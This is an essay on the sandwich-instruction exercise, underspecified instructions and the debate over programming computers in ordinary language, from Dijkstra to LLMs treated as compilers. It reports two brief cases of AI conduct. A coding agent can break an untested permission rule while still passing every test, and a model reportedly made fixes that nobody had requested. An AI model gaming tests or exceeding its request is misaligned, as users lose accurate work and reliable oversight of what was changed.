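# Precise Instructions for Computers, and Whether Language Models Remove the Need for Them

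## The sandwich exercise and what it teaches

A computer program is a list of instructions that a machine carries out. Programmers have mostly written these lists in programming languages, which are artificial languages whose permitted phrases each have a fixed meaning. They have also had to write down every step that matters, because the machine will not add one they forgot. People can leave out obvious steps when they instruct each other. Someone who asks a friend for a sandwich does not need to mention taking the lid off the jar, because the friend will do it anyway.

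Language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text or code on request, let people leave more out of their instructions to computers. They can turn a sentence or two of ordinary English into a working program, supplying many steps that the sentence omitted. Some people conclude that precise instruction is becoming obsolete. Others think the models only hide the places where the instruction was imprecise. The dispute is easier to follow once you know what people omit when they give instructions, which computing teachers demonstrate with bread, peanut butter and jelly.

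### How a class runs it

The students write instructions for making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The teacher follows them word for word in front of the class, using real food. It goes wrong, usually within a line or two, and the students rewrite their instructions.

Purdue University's *The Microprocessor* (2019) is a fairly standard script for the exercise. It is a copy of a 1999 lesson for grades 4 to 8 that goes back to a teaching kit from the chipmaker Intel. The teacher plays a robot and may exaggerate the part. Small groups each write a whole program if the class has forty minutes. In the twenty-five-minute version, students call out instructions, and the teacher writes the first four or five on the board and then tries them. If the instruction is to put the peanut butter on the bread, the teacher may put the jar on the bread. The teacher then asks what went wrong, and the class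 "de-bugs" the list.

The teacher acts as a literal executor, a person or machine that carries out the words of an instruction and supplies nothing they leave out. Purdue University's *PBJ Algorithm Recording Sheet* tells students in advance that there will be "no guessing or interpreting" and gives them space to note what surprised them before they revise.

Teachers have changed nearly everything else about the exercise. Hamilton, a programming teacher who described his version on a software developers' wiki, made students follow the instructions they had written for homework in front of the class. Writing teachers use the exercise too. In an Education World lesson plan, pupils swap directions, and the teacher grades them on the sandwiches their partners make. The school computing programme TEALS offers tooth-brushing as an alternative to sandwich-making.

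Whether students see the result of each command before choosing the next matters more than the choice of food. Zierden (2022), in *Making a PB+J*, describes a ten-minute spoken version for first- and second-year university students, who tend to begin with something like "open the bread". Because they speak their commands one at a time, they can see when one goes wrong and repair it at once. Boston University's *Engineering Processes* starts the same way, but then has students imagine pressing the robot's "go" button and heading for the couch. The instructions must then include every check the students were making by eye, which is much harder.

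### A four-line recipe, line by line

Mary Pat (2000), in *Programming a Robot to Make a Peanut Butter & Jelly Sandwich*, recalled what her third-grade classmates near Atlanta usually wrote when they got this task in 1983. Without its last line, about eating the sandwich, and very slightly reworded, it went like this:

1. Get the peanut butter, the jelly and the bread.
2. Put the peanut butter on the bread.
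3. Put the jelly on the bread.
4. Put the bread together.

Suppose a table holds a sliced loaf in a bag with a twist tie, two jars with their lids on, a knife, a chopping board and a roll of paper towels. Someone who follows instructions literally walks up to it with empty hands.

Line 1 almost works. The executor picks up both jars and the loaf but keeps holding them, because nobody wrote where to put them. Nobody mentioned a knife either.

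The executor follows line 2, the famous one, to the letter by setting the jar on top of the loaf. "Peanut butter" can mean the jar or its contents, and "bread" can mean the loaf or a slice. Line 2 is therefore an underspecified instruction, meaning that two or more different results would satisfy it but the person who wrote it wants only some of them. The class wanted a slice with peanut butter spread on one side. This is the intended result, which means whatever the person would accept on seeing it, even if they never described it.

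So the class changes line 2 to "spread peanut butter on a slice of bread". This makes clear what goes on what, but the slices are still in the bag and the lid is still on the jar. *Peanut Butter Programming* gives a first-hand account of a high-school student who played the executor for a class of second-graders and, at this stage, tried to force the knife through the lid of a closed jelly jar. The new line also doesn't specify what to spread with, so the executor could use a finger. The class adds "pick up the knife" and then "open the jar". Both lines are necessary, but they are in the wrong order, because the executor now has a knife in one hand, a jar in the other and no hand for the lid. The word "spread" also doesn't specify when to stop, so the executor keeps spreading over the same slice until somebody says to stop.

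Line 3 repeats all of these faults and adds another. It omits which slice the jelly goes on, so the jelly may well end up on top of the peanut butter. This does little harm. With a bare slice on top, many people would still eat the sandwich, and for them it counts as an intended result even though nobody in the room had pictured it. They may mind more that the knife has left peanut butter in the jelly jar.

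As for line 4, two slices lying edge to edge on the board are together. So are two slices with their sticky faces outward.

After enough rounds, the class might have this:

1. Take the twist tie off the bread bag.
2. Take two slices out of the bag and lay them flat on the board, side by side.
3. Unscrew the lids of both jars and put the lids on the table.
4. Pick up the knife by its handle.
5. Hold the peanut butter jar steady with your free hand, and with the blade lift out a lump the size of a walnut. Let go of the jar.
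6. Spread the lump over the upper face of the left slice. If you can still see bare bread on that face, go back to step 5.
7. Wipe the blade clean with a paper towel.
8. Do steps 5 and 6 again, with the jelly jar in place of the peanut butter jar and the right slice in place of the left.
9. Put the knife down.
10. Pick up the left slice by its edges, turn it over and lay it on the right slice, so that the peanut butter touches the jelly and the corners line up. Stop.

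The old line 1 has gone, because everything it fetched was on the table to begin with. The repairs fall into five kinds.

| What was missing | How it showed | The repair |
|---|---|---|
| A step | The bag and the jars stay shut | Steps 1 and 3 open them |
| An object | Nothing to spread with, nowhere to lay the slices | The knife in step 4, the board in step 2 |
| A clear reference | The jar sits on the loaf; the slices lie edge to edge | "The upper face of the left slice"; "the peanut butter touches the jelly" |
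| The order | The executor holds the knife before the lid is off | The lids come off in step 3, and the knife waits for step 4 |
| A stopping condition | The spreading never ends | The test for bare bread in step 6 |

The ten steps work in this kitchen but not in every kitchen. If the jar is nearly empty, the blade comes out clean, the bread is still bare, and the executor goes back to step 5 forever. In a similar trap from Boston University's plan, a robot must turn the cap until it loosens, but someone has already opened the jar. Even "left" is ambiguous, because a class facing the teacher sees the board from the other side.

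The students also had to decide how much peanut butter is enough. Boston University suggests weighing the slice or measuring the percentage of its surface that the peanut butter covers. A required weight or percentage belongs in a specification, which is a statement, in ordinary or formal language, of what a program or the result of a task must satisfy. The students began with a very short specification, the name of a sandwich, and the exercise asked them only for steps. But step 6 includes a test, and to write it they had to decide what a finished slice looks like, so they ended up specifying the sandwich as well as how to make it.

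A friend given the original four lines would have chosen a knife, a slice and a thickness without mentioning it. Each of those choices is a silent assumption, which is a choice the executor makes, without telling the person, where the instruction doesn't specify one. *Robot sandwich maker*, from South Australia's Department for Education, reports that students sometimes call the steps a recipe takes for granted the "secret steps". Most silent assumptions between people who share a kitchen turn out right, which is probably why nobody notices them until a teacher follows the instructions literally and puts the jar on the loaf.

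### Where it came from

Nobody seems to know who invented the exercise, but its aim is older than any dated example of it. In *Programming-Languages as a Conceptual Framework for Teaching Mathematics*, Feurzeig, Papert and colleagues (1969) reported on the first fifteen months of a project to teach children mathematics with Logo, a programming language they had designed for the purpose. They argued that pupils are used to a "sympathetic listener" who interprets them reasonably and tolerates gaps, so the formality of a mathematics lesson seems arbitrary. With a computer, they expected, pupils would have to be precise to get the machine to do something, rather than because of the "arbitrary edict of a teacher".

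The earliest dated trace of the sandwich version is from 1983, in a recollection Mary Pat gave seventeen years later. Her school had a few Apple II computers, which it used mostly for drills, and the adults wanted the children to learn what a program was. The children wrote their instructions on a mimeographed worksheet. She recalls that nobody carried them out and that the adults were content with a short recipe. Mary Pat, who had done some programming at home, filled both sides of the sheet and had her robot find the cabinet, go to it and grasp the door handle. *PB&J Humor* includes its author's memory of a third-grade class, from the time when the school's Apple IIs arrived, in which the teacher did follow the recipes and put the jar on the bread.

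The exercise appeared in print in the 1990s. C. D. Ollis wrote a lesson plan in 1995 called *Computing with Peanut Butter and Jelly Sandwiches*, and the Intel version was in circulation by 1999. Janet Davis and Samuel Rebelsky published a conference paper on it in 2007, *Food-First Computer Science*. A reader who replied to Sudol in *First Day Activities*, a post on a computer science teachers' blog, recommended that paper for its directions for starting a course or a lesson on algorithms. More recently, the exercise has spread by video. *Making first day fun* describes how an instructor who teaches programming to mathematics students at Boise State University copied it from a recording of CS50, Harvard's introductory course, after finding another video called the Exact Instruction Challenge.

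The sandwich exercise may not have begun as a lesson about computers. According to an article from Provo City School District in Utah, twenty years earlier the same exercise taught pupils to record the steps of an experiment. In both cases, pupils learn to write for a reader who won't fill in missing steps, and computers are the best-known example of such a reader.

### What students take away from it

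The best records come from Rebelsky, who teaches the first computer science course at Grinnell College in Iowa and was collecting sandwich instructions by February 2000. The answers Grinnell posted that month run from five lines to most of a page, and one begins with a trip to the grocery store. The answer most like a program has eight numbered steps. It lists its assumptions (the reader knows what bread, peanut butter, jelly and a knife are), identifies the correct face of the slice as the one with the largest surface area, and repeats two steps until the peanut butter covers it, but it has no step for taking the lid off a jar.

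In the exercise prompt in *CSC151.02 2014S, Class 01*, Rebelsky (2014) warned students to assume he was lazy and as clueless as computer science professors are supposed to be. If they told him to open something, he would probably throw it against the wall. Besides the need to be specific, students noted afterwards that a writer has to know what the audience knows, that it helps to watch the instructions working step by step, and that screw-top and pop-top jars need different instructions.

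That autumn Rebelsky asked a new class to write down two things they had learned on the first day, and Grinnell College (2014) published the answers. Fourteen students wrote some version of "computers take everything literally", with the advice to state which end of the knife to grab. Others mentioned the order of operations, or the need to revise after a trial. One student considered errors, and wrote that the person following the instructions should not go on to scoop if the cap has not come off. Another wrote that one should never assume anything, which Rebelsky called a bit extreme. He was right, since any instruction assumes at least that the reader knows the words.

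In the debriefing in Rebelsky's *CSC 151.01, Class 01*, from a later year, the class concluded that general instructions, which must work with other loaves and other jars, are much harder to write than instructions for one particular loaf. They must include tests of their inputs: if the bag has a twist tie, do one thing; if it has a plastic clip, do another; otherwise, pull it apart. At Boise State, the students noticed that spreading jelly is the same job as spreading peanut butter, only with a different jar. This led them to functions, which are named blocks of steps that a program can reuse (step 8 above is a crude example).

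Nobody appears to have tested whether the exercise makes people better at programming by comparing the later programs of students who did it with those of students who did not. The available evidence comes from similar activities. *Computational Thinking in Education* (2017), a literature review, covers research on "unplugged" lessons, which teach computing ideas without a computer. In one of these lessons, Marching Orders, a student tells another how to draw a shape. Researchers held focus groups with fourth-graders and found that the children recognised the need for specific instructions but struggled to produce them. In another study, seventh-graders who had unplugged lessons for two hours a week thought computer science was less fun and less interesting afterwards than they had before.

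By contrast, *Food for Thought* (Rankin, 2019) reports that unplugged activities built on students' knowledge of food raised the retention of African American women in an introductory course. The paper is an experience report, and staying in a course is different from writing good programs.

The Marching Orders result shows that noticing a gap in an instruction is easier than writing instructions without gaps, and the sandwich exercise mostly trains people to notice gaps. With adults it may not do even that. *PB&J Humor* describes trying the exercise on a group of nonprogrammers and expecting the usual chaos, but every one of them wrote detailed instructions, and one wrote so much that she had to be asked to wrap it up. Teachers also run the exercise for other reasons, chiefly to calm students who are frightened of programming, and the Boise State account suggests that it does this well.

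### The teacher misreads on purpose

A student in Sam Rebelsky's 2014 class put the main objection to the exercise on the board: Rebelsky intentionally misinterprets directions. Rebelsky replied that in his experience computers do too, which isn't really true.

In *Sandwich 'Bot Directions*, Lindaas (2000) coached volunteers to play a robot that makes snacks from graham crackers and frosting. When told "Take the frosting out", the robot could walk out of the building and down the sidewalk until the programmers ran after it with a written command to stop and return. Computers don't misread instructions this way. A programming language has a fixed set of operations with defined meanings, and a line that doesn't fit its grammar produces an error message. When the young Mary Pat typed PIRNT for PRINT at home, the machine stopped instead of acting on some unintended meaning. A program that the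 machine accepts can still go wrong, but that happens because the programmer expected a line to mean something other than its one defined meaning.

The teacher with the jar therefore doesn't quite fit the definition of a literal executor. "Put the peanut butter on the bread" mentions neither a jar nor a knife, so someone who supplied nothing would have to stand still and report that the instruction was incomplete. The teacher makes an unstated assumption, as a helpful friend would, but chooses the one the class will like least.

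The developers who argued under Hamilton's account on the wiki raised a related objection. One asked why taking a slice from an open bag is a single operation when taking one from a closed bag needs an extra step, and why nobody has to describe the path of the fingers. The teacher can always break a step down further, or start the story earlier, with buying the peanut butter, so the student is bound to fail. This critic held that the exercise is fair only if the teacher first gives the students an instruction set they may use. Without one, any instructions they invent are valid, and the teacher should not mark them wrong. Another complaint was about the habits of good programmers, who divide a problem into parts and put off the details, so a job applicant who had not written down every step might be the better hire.

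Hamilton answered that he was teaching low-level languages, in which a programmer works close to the machine's own operations, and that he was horrified by how little his students knew about putting steps in sequence. Someone else conceded that a list of allowed instructions would make the exercise more accurate, but replied that a first lesson cannot be complete and is meant to show that a computer's instruction set is very different from ours. That seems to justify spending ten minutes on the exercise on the first day of a course, but it gives less support to the conclusion students tend to draw, that they should have written more. How much more they needed to write depends entirely on what the executor can already do.

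Some versions of the exercise address the objection by limiting the robot to a list of commands. In Intel's *High-Tech Sandwiches* (2010), the students first write a short robot language, with commands such as "open hand", "grasp object" and "scoop", and then write the recipe in it. Boston University's version fixes the list in advance. The robot has two arms that move up, down, left and right, wrists that turn, and grippers that open and close. When a student says to pick up the knife, the robot answers "Does not compute", much as a real machine would. But a few lines later a student says to move an arm forward, and the person playing the robot obeys, though "forward" is not on the list.

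The exercise combines two lessons: the steps must be complete, and the writer must know what the executor can already do, because whether the steps are complete depends on that. The ten-step recipe is complete for someone who can unscrew a lid, but far too short for a pair of grippers.

A programmer can look up the repertoire in the language's manual, but Rebelsky's students have no manual, and neither does anyone who types a request to a language model. In January 2025, when he had switched to nut butter and banana, a student rightly asked whether they could assume that he knew how to peel a banana. He responded by marveling that bananas could be peeled at all (Rebelsky, 2025, *Day one of classes, Spring 2025 (#1328)*).

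## Arguments for and against instructing computers in ordinary language

People argued over whether computers should take instructions in English decades before any computer could do much with them. Most current arguments about instructing language models in ordinary language repeat points that computer scientists made in the 1960s and 1970s. The earlier arguments are worth knowing because their writers had to reason about such machines without being able to try one.

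### The case for English in 1966

In the conference paper *The use of English as a programming language*, Sammet (1966) made "a personal plea" for programming in English, or in whatever language the user spoke. Thompson (1966) explained how this could work in *English for the Computer*, drawing on an experimental system called DEACON.

Thompson proposed restricting what the English was about while leaving its grammar fairly free. Suppose a computer stores only facts about ships and ports. Each noun then refers to a stored record, and each rule of grammar can have a matching operation on those records, so that the meaning of a sentence is whatever the operations do. Under that restriction, Thompson held, English "essentially becomes a formal language". The restriction also removes much of the ambiguity. "Which ships are in ports with cranes?" has two readings, because either the ships or the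 ports could have the cranes. If the computer records cranes only for ports, it can discard the reading in which the ships have them. Thompson reported that DEACON often eliminated extra readings this way, and expected users to resolve the rest in conversation with the machine.

He wanted English for military and management staff who needed an answer from their data right away, and for users who were still unsure what their problem was, because it would let them think about the problem instead of how to translate it. For a calculation that someone will run many times, he preferred an algebraic language with no ambiguities. He also remarked that ambiguity gets into ordinary programming anyway, when somebody defines the problem before the programmer starts.

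In *Foundations of the case for natural-language programming*, Halpern (1967) disputed his opponents' main assumption. He argued that it was far from clear that a notation modelled on mathematics solved any pressing problem in practical programming. He also criticised fellow supporters of natural-language programming for spreading invalid ideas.

Some of those allies had concentrated on making programs look like English. COBOL, a business language from around 1960, has English-like statements in a small number of fixed formats. McCarthy (1990), in *Programming a computer in English*, compared the result to a tank controlled by reins and spurs. He thought some parts of a procedure are much easier to explain in ordinary language because people can rely on the listener's common sense and refer back to what they said before, and that syntax has little to do with it.

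### Dijkstra's objection

Edsger Dijkstra wanted programmers to reason about programs as mathematicians reason about theorems. His essay EWD667, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979), is still widely quoted against instructing computers in English. It begins with a complaint as old as computers, that the machine carries out its instructions even when a moment's thought would reveal an obvious mistake. High-level languages, which let programmers write formulas and named steps instead of the machine's own codes, helped a bit because many silly mistakes now produced an error message instead of a wrong answer. But the machine still carried out its instructions literally, and some people wanted one that they could instruct in their native language and that would take over more of the work.

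Dijkstra doubted that instructing computers in ordinary language would leave people with less to do. He argued that communication between a person and a machine adds to the work each already does, and that changing how they communicate may increase the work for both. *Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding*, by Haldar, splits the work of communicating into stating the wish, interpreting it, resolving ambiguities and checking that the result is what the person meant. A request like "Make me a sandwich" is easy to state, but somebody still has to check the result. Dijkstra cited only "sobering experience" for his claim, so it is a reason to count all of this work but not evidence of how much there is.

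Dijkstra also argued that symbols help the person writing them catch mistakes. A formal text has to obey a few simple rules, and the writer can check each line against them. Ordinary language has no such check, and its "naturalness", he wrote, is the ease of making statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". For example, "10% off, and then another 10% off, makes 20% off" sounds fine, but writing it as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 shows that the discount is 19%. Dijkstra's history of mathematics, in which the Greeks got stuck because they worked in words and pictures, is extremely compressed, but he was right that notation lets schoolchildren do what once took a genius. McCarthy, who had more sympathy for English, agreed that even a simple equation is harder to follow in prose.

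Dijkstra guessed that if computers had accepted only people's native languages from the start, computer science would consist mainly of the "black art" of getting from those languages to a well-defined formal system, and that doing it well might take a few thousand years. Thompson's system, DEACON, fits this view. English worked in DEACON because its designers had first confined the language to a few categories and fixed an operation for every rule.

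Dijkstra ended by saying he had a gut feeling that machines programmed in people's native languages would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use".

### What language models have refuted

Computers that can follow instructions in ordinary language were difficult to make, but they now exist. Wolfram (2010) correctly predicted this in *Programming with Natural Language Is Actually Going to Work*, though one of his reasons for hope was that a computer might find the right program by searching through possible ones. Syme (2025) writes in *On Natural Language Programming* that well-written prose is now enough to guide computers repeatedly through tasks people care about.

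*On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models*, a column in a leading computing journal, offers a mathematical argument against replacing precise instructions with English. For some quite simple formal specification languages, the time needed to find a program that satisfies a specification probably grows exponentially with the specification's length. Those languages are in effect parts of English, so finding programs that satisfy English specifications can't be easier. This is right about the worst case, but it applies equally to human programmers, who still manage to write programs, and it is little guide to how hard people's actual requests are.

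Nobody has really tested Dijkstra's guess that people who could instruct computers only in ordinary language would need a few thousand years to develop a good enough formal system. He imagined a world with no formal languages, whereas models learned to write Python from the Python that people had already written. People do keep going back to formal systems, however. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026) describes using a model to help build a small formal language for the behaviour of distributed systems, and then to translate English requests into it. This is fairly close to what Dijkstra called the "black art" of getting from ordinary language to a formal system, though it took much less time than he guessed.

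The other half of his gut feeling was about use, and the best reply to it comes from Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services. In *On the success of ‘natural language programming’* (2025), Brooker grants that English is ambiguous. He gives the example of Paxos, a method by which several computers reach agreement, where ambiguous prose in a published description led to a common bug in implementations. But he points out that almost every program already starts as somebody's request in ordinary language, and that software teams handle the ambiguity by using common sense and talking. If a customer asks for the daily average, the engineer asks whether that means the mean or the median. Language models let the computer join this conversation, and Brooker thinks critics are wrong to treat each extra round of it as a failure.

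This answers the objection that an English request has to be perfect before work can start, but it doesn't fully answer Dijkstra. Brooker more or less admits this when he says it may not be obvious that the current answer is wrong and needs another round. The conversation about averages went well because the engineer asked which one the customer meant. An executor that silently picked the mean would return a reasonable number, and the customer would have no reason to question it. When exact answers matter, Brooker would go back to formal languages or have the machine restate its understanding for the customer to check.

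Haldar replies that Dijkstra had sorting algorithms and operating systems in mind, and that many modern applications have no fixed standard of correctness. Their developers find out what they want by building something and looking at it. This is true of much software, but developers can only find out that they dislike a choice if they see it.

### Is a prompt the next high-level language?

A compiler is a program that translates a high-level language, such as Python, into the machine's own instructions. Programmers once wrote those instructions by hand, or used a readable version of them called assembly language. Hardly any programmers now write either one, or even look at what the compiler produces. Haldar, in *LLMs are compilers*, argues that the prompt, the request a person types to a model, is the next step up from high-level languages, and that programmers will stop reading Python for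 the same reason they stopped reading assembly. Dash (2026) makes the same comparison for newer tools that write all the code.

The excitement has a precedent in the 1954 report that introduced Fortran, which promised that the language would virtually eliminate coding and debugging. *Let's talk about LLMs* quotes the software engineer David Parnas, who said that "automatic programming" had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than was available at the time.

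Compilers fill in details too, so the comparison is right on that point. In an essay on the subject, Keles says that high-level languages are useful because programmers give up control. The programmer no longer decides where each piece of code sits in memory, and in many languages doesn't manage memory at all. In exchange, the language defines what the programmer can still rely on. For example, a C program that requests a block of memory gets either a block of at least that size or a signal that the request failed, but the system determines where the block sits.

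A compiler chooses how to carry out a computation that the program has already specified, but a model may first have to choose which computation the user wants. In Brooker's example of the average, if sales on three days are 1, 2 and 9, the mean is 4 and the median is 2. The request "show me the average" allows either answer, so the model has to choose between them. A programmer who writes "add the numbers and divide by how many there are" in a programming language has specified the mean, and the compiler can arrange the additions in any way that produces 4.

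*dijkstra coding agents and natural language programming* makes the same point by comparing inputs. A compiler's input is already a program, but a prompt usually isn't, even when it goes to a coding agent, a language model that can read and edit files and run programs over many steps. The agent can test its work, but only against what somebody thought to test. In the essay's example, if no test covers a rule that only administrators may make a certain change, the agent can break the rule and still pass every test.

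People who dislike the comparison more often complain that models are unpredictable. Martin Fowler, quoted in *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction*, could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get the same bugs each time, whereas the same prompt may produce different programs. Haldar replies in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* that engineers have always built things from unreliable parts, and that the comparison was only about the step up in abstraction. Fowler's observation is correct, but I don't think it matters much. A model that chose the mean every time would be predictable but still wrong for a customer who wanted the median. Keles makes the same argument, saying that even if a model never made things up and always delivered a plausible program, "Give me a note-taking app" would still describe an enormous number of programs.

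*Large Language Models* (Marcondes, Almeida and Novais, 2023) is an early academic defence of the comparison between language models and compilers. The researchers gave ChatGPT a classroom problem in which five soldiers fetch cookies for an impatient queen and a program must find who brought the most. In one run ChatGPT asked for more information, and in another it went ahead and wrote the program. They then rewrote the problem in set notation and judged the resulting code not necessarily better or more readable. However, the original wording doesn't specify what happens if two soldiers tie for first place, while the set notation seems to settle this by picking the lowest-numbered one. Checking whether the code reads well would not reveal that difference. The researchers expect a proper compiler of this kind to ask the programmer when information is missing or ambiguous. Such clarifying questions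 would fix much of what is wrong with the comparison, if models asked them at the right times.

Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, points out that all the major compilers have bugs. But when someone reports a bug, the maintainers can find the faulty lines, repair them and add a test that shows if the fault returns. Nobody can yet do this with the billions of numbers inside a language model. Researchers who designed a language for writing prompts also could not give it one fixed meaning. *Imprompt* (2026) explains that prompts lack an agreed set of basic operations, so each compiler for the language in effect defines for itself what a program means.

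### Jackson's friends

Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, tried instructing a model in ordinary language when GPT-4 was new and wrote about it on his site, Essence of Software. Some of his predictions about what models would never do now look wrong. His examples are still useful because they show what the model assumed even when it wrote competent code.

Jackson's father had recorded the family tree in a huge text file. Jackson showed ChatGPT one entry and asked for a function to read it, without explaining the format. ChatGPT correctly interpreted the entry's line "0001 chld 02 0505 0014" to mean that person 0001 had a second child, person 0505, whose other parent was person 0014. This saved Jackson from writing a page of explanation.

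Next he wanted code for friendship on a social network, where friends can see each other's posts. He deliberately described it in abstract terms, as a graph of nodes with items attached, and asked for a method that "connects a node n1 to a node n2". The program made the connection one-way, so if you friended someone, you could read their posts but they couldn't read yours. When he asked instead for a method "for connecting one node to another", the connection went both ways. Few people would expect this rewording to change who can read whose posts, and neither wording specifies whether the connection should be one-way or two-way.

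Jackson then told the model that this was about friends on a social media app. The model made friendship mutual, and it contradicted his request by adding an exception that let users read their own posts. Jackson had asked for users to have access to a post if one of their friends wrote it. Nobody is listed as their own friend, so his rule would have kept users from reading their own posts. Jackson was delighted with the change, as most people would be.

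The word "friend" conveyed more than the whole careful description in terms of nodes, because it brought in what people normally expect of friendship, including an expectation that Jackson had forgotten to state. But the model's one-way connection and its exception for your own posts were unstated assumptions, and Jackson knew about them because he reads JavaScript. A user who doesn't would have learned about the one-way connection when a friend complained, and might never have discovered the exception. This is why Jackson rejects the comparison with compilers. People can depend on a compiler because its instructions are unambiguous, whereas a model is attractive because it accepts a vague specification, and nothing guarantees that it will interpret it as you intended.

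He has since moved towards changing how the software is built. *Challenges of AI-based software development* (Jackson and Meng, 2026) proposes giving each function that users care about its own piece of code, written in terms that match the function. That should make it easier to find where in the code a model made a particular decision.

### The sandwich exercise applied to models

Pruett, in *LLMs Can Make Sandwiches*, thinks the exercise with the bread and the jars is now mostly of historical interest, like punch cards, because models have already learned that bread comes in slices and jars have lids. He argues that engineers who still spell everything out get worse results because they stop the model from using what it has learned. He compares two prompts. In one, the engineer tells the model to split a string at the spaces, capitalise the first letter of each word and join the words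 again. In the other, the engineer asks for a function that converts a string to title case.

The second is better because the step-by-step version turns "gone with the wind" into "Gone With The Wind", with a capital on "the" that hardly any style guide would accept. The engineer's steps were precise, but they specified the wrong result. In *What Kind of Programming is Natural Language Programming?*, Syme makes a similar case for saying less. He thinks that what we call ambiguity is often useful generality, because the person giving the instruction doesn't mind which of several results they get.

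But "title case" is also ambiguous. Associated Press style gives "Gone With the Wind", while the Chicago manual gives "Gone with the Wind". The difference doesn't matter to someone who would accept either, but an editor at a publisher that follows Chicago may not realize that the instruction is underspecified. This is consistent with Pruett's advice to be precise about the outcome and flexible about how to reach it. People who follow this advice don't have to write down most steps, but they still have to decide which outcomes they care about. The computer also still executes the function literally once the model has written it.

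Charlie Graham also used the sandwich example in a newsletter essay about working with models, and his readers took it as a warning. One commenter concluded that failures are usually the prompter's fault. Another made a joke that resembles Dijkstra's thought experiment, suggesting a restricted, formal language for prompts that a model could interpret without ambiguity, and proposing to call it Python.

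One sceptic posted a short Python program and asked how anyone would prompt for it. The program solved the equations 4x − 2xy = 0 and 2y + xy − 2y² = 0 using Newton's method, which starts from a guess and repeatedly corrects it using the slopes of the two formulas. Another reader answered with a one-sentence prompt that stated the equations, named the method and asked for the last 10 of 20 rounds. A model's first attempt almost worked. The model revised the code after seeing the error message, and the reader cheerfully admitted to having no idea whether the new version was correct. The sceptic replied that the handwritten program's author had tested it and knew it was correct.

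The posted program is incorrect. It uses 2 − x − 4y for a slope that should be 2 + x − 4y, has x where another slope needs y, and prints nine rounds instead of ten. Testing could easily miss these errors. The equations have three solutions, and the program still finds the right answer when it starts close to x = y = 0 or x = y = 2. When it starts near x = 0, y = 1, its estimates drift away from the solution.

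A programming language doesn't protect people from mistakes they can't see. Python checks that a line is well formed, so it accepts a well-formed line that gives the wrong slope. The notation does help afterwards, since anyone who knows some calculus can find the exact character that is wrong. The argument is fairly favorable to the one-sentence prompt, but the prompt's author had written the equations in algebra.

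### Twenty open choices

Suppose, as an illustration, that a request leaves 20 choices open and the user has a preference on each. If the executor has a 95% chance of guessing each preference correctly, independently of the others, the chance that it gets all 20 right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Experiments with real requests have measured how often models guess wrong, but the calculation is useful whatever the true rate.

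Now suppose the user wants to make sure of all 20. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. With an executor that has no habits, the user must settle 20 such questions, which takes 20 bits. If the executor usually guesses right and the user knows its habits, most of the answers are unsurprising and the user can leave them out. A choice that goes the usual way with probability p takes, on average,

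−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. At p = 0.95 that is about 0.29, and 20 choices take about 5.7.

| Chance that each guess is right | All 20 right with no further instruction | Average number wrong | Bits needed by a user who knows the habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no habits) | about 1 in a million | 10 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 | 5.7 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 | 1.6 |

People who say they no longer need to be precise are noticing a large saving in words, which comes from defaults that the user and the executor share. Friends in a kitchen save words in the same way. The user still has to say where this particular wish differs from the defaults. If the defaults match what the user wants with probability 0.95, that is one choice in 20 on average, and the message can be as short as "the usual, but no butter".

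But the user can send that message only if they know what the usual is. Someone who wants no butter and doesn't know that the executor adds it won't think to mention it. They can spell out all 20 choices, which gives up the saving, or say nothing and accept the 36%. If the executor shows its guesses, they can read the list and correct the occasional wrong one. Reading the list takes much less work than writing it, and lets the user correct even choices they had never thought about.

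A model's habits are hard to learn in advance because they can depend on details of the prompt that seem unrelated to the choice the model is making. Willison (2026) reports a finding from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Fable 5.2 on small coding tasks. If the prompt described the code as the model's own, the model often merged duplicated code and sometimes made related fixes that nobody had requested. If the prompt said the code was someone else's, or didn't mention ownership, the model tended to build on the existing code, including the duplicates.

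Real choices are not independent, either. A person with one unusual wish probably has several, because they work in an unusual field or have an unusual reason for asking. If each guess is still right 95% of the time but the mistakes cluster, more than 36% of requests come out entirely right, but the mistakes fall more heavily on fewer people. In the extreme case, 95% of users get everything they wanted from a vague request, and the other 5% get all 20 choices wrong.

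## Experiments with people who write instructions

The teacher in the sandwich exercise looks for gaps and sometimes invents them. Psychologists have also asked people who can't program to write instructions for somebody else, and counted the omissions. More recently, researchers have given such instructions to language models and tested the results.

### Fourteen students and a new file clerk

*Natural language programming* (Miller, 1981) reports an experiment at IBM in which 14 college students who were unfamiliar with computers were paid to write procedures for searching a company's personnel records. The company kept a salary file and a personal file, both ordered alphabetically by name, and a job file ordered by employee number. To find a job title from a name alone, a person first had to look up the employee number in the personal file.

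The students imagined that they were training a new clerk. Miller asked them for detail, especially about how to make decisions, and required at least five steps for each of six problems. The students were reluctant to go into detail and told Miller that the problems were straightforward and needed little explanation. They began typing almost at once and changed hardly anything afterwards. Miller then counted the necessary actions they had left out.

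| Problem | Files needed | Actions omitted by all 14 students together |
|---|---|---|
| List photographers rated "superior" | Job | 1 |
| List people over 50 who earn more than $8 an hour | Salary, personal | 1 |
| List people aged 64 or more with at least 20 years' experience | Personal, job | 13 |
| List technicians earning $6 an hour or more, and unmarried people earning less than $6 | All three | 54 |
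| List everyone's wages for the last pay period | Salary | 17 |
| Enter a new employee | All three | 16 |

In the fourth problem, where students left out almost four actions each, they often forgot the steps for getting from the salary file to the job file or back. In the wage problem, they left out looking up the hourly pay or multiplying it by the hours worked. A clerk would probably have done the multiplication anyway. Miller didn't have a clerk carry out the procedures, so the counts of missing actions show how far the procedures fell short of what someone or something that follows instructions literally would need. That is a stricter standard than whether a person would have produced the right list.

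Miller thought the wage problem was clearly stated. But the salary file also lists the company's deductions for savings bonds, and the request for "the wages they should receive" doesn't specify whether to subtract them.

Miller had two explanations for why harder problems brought more omissions. The students might have known how to solve the problems but described their solutions in a way that a computer couldn't use, or they might not have worked out full solutions. The data fit both explanations. The difference matters because a computer that understands English would help with the first difficulty but much less with the second.

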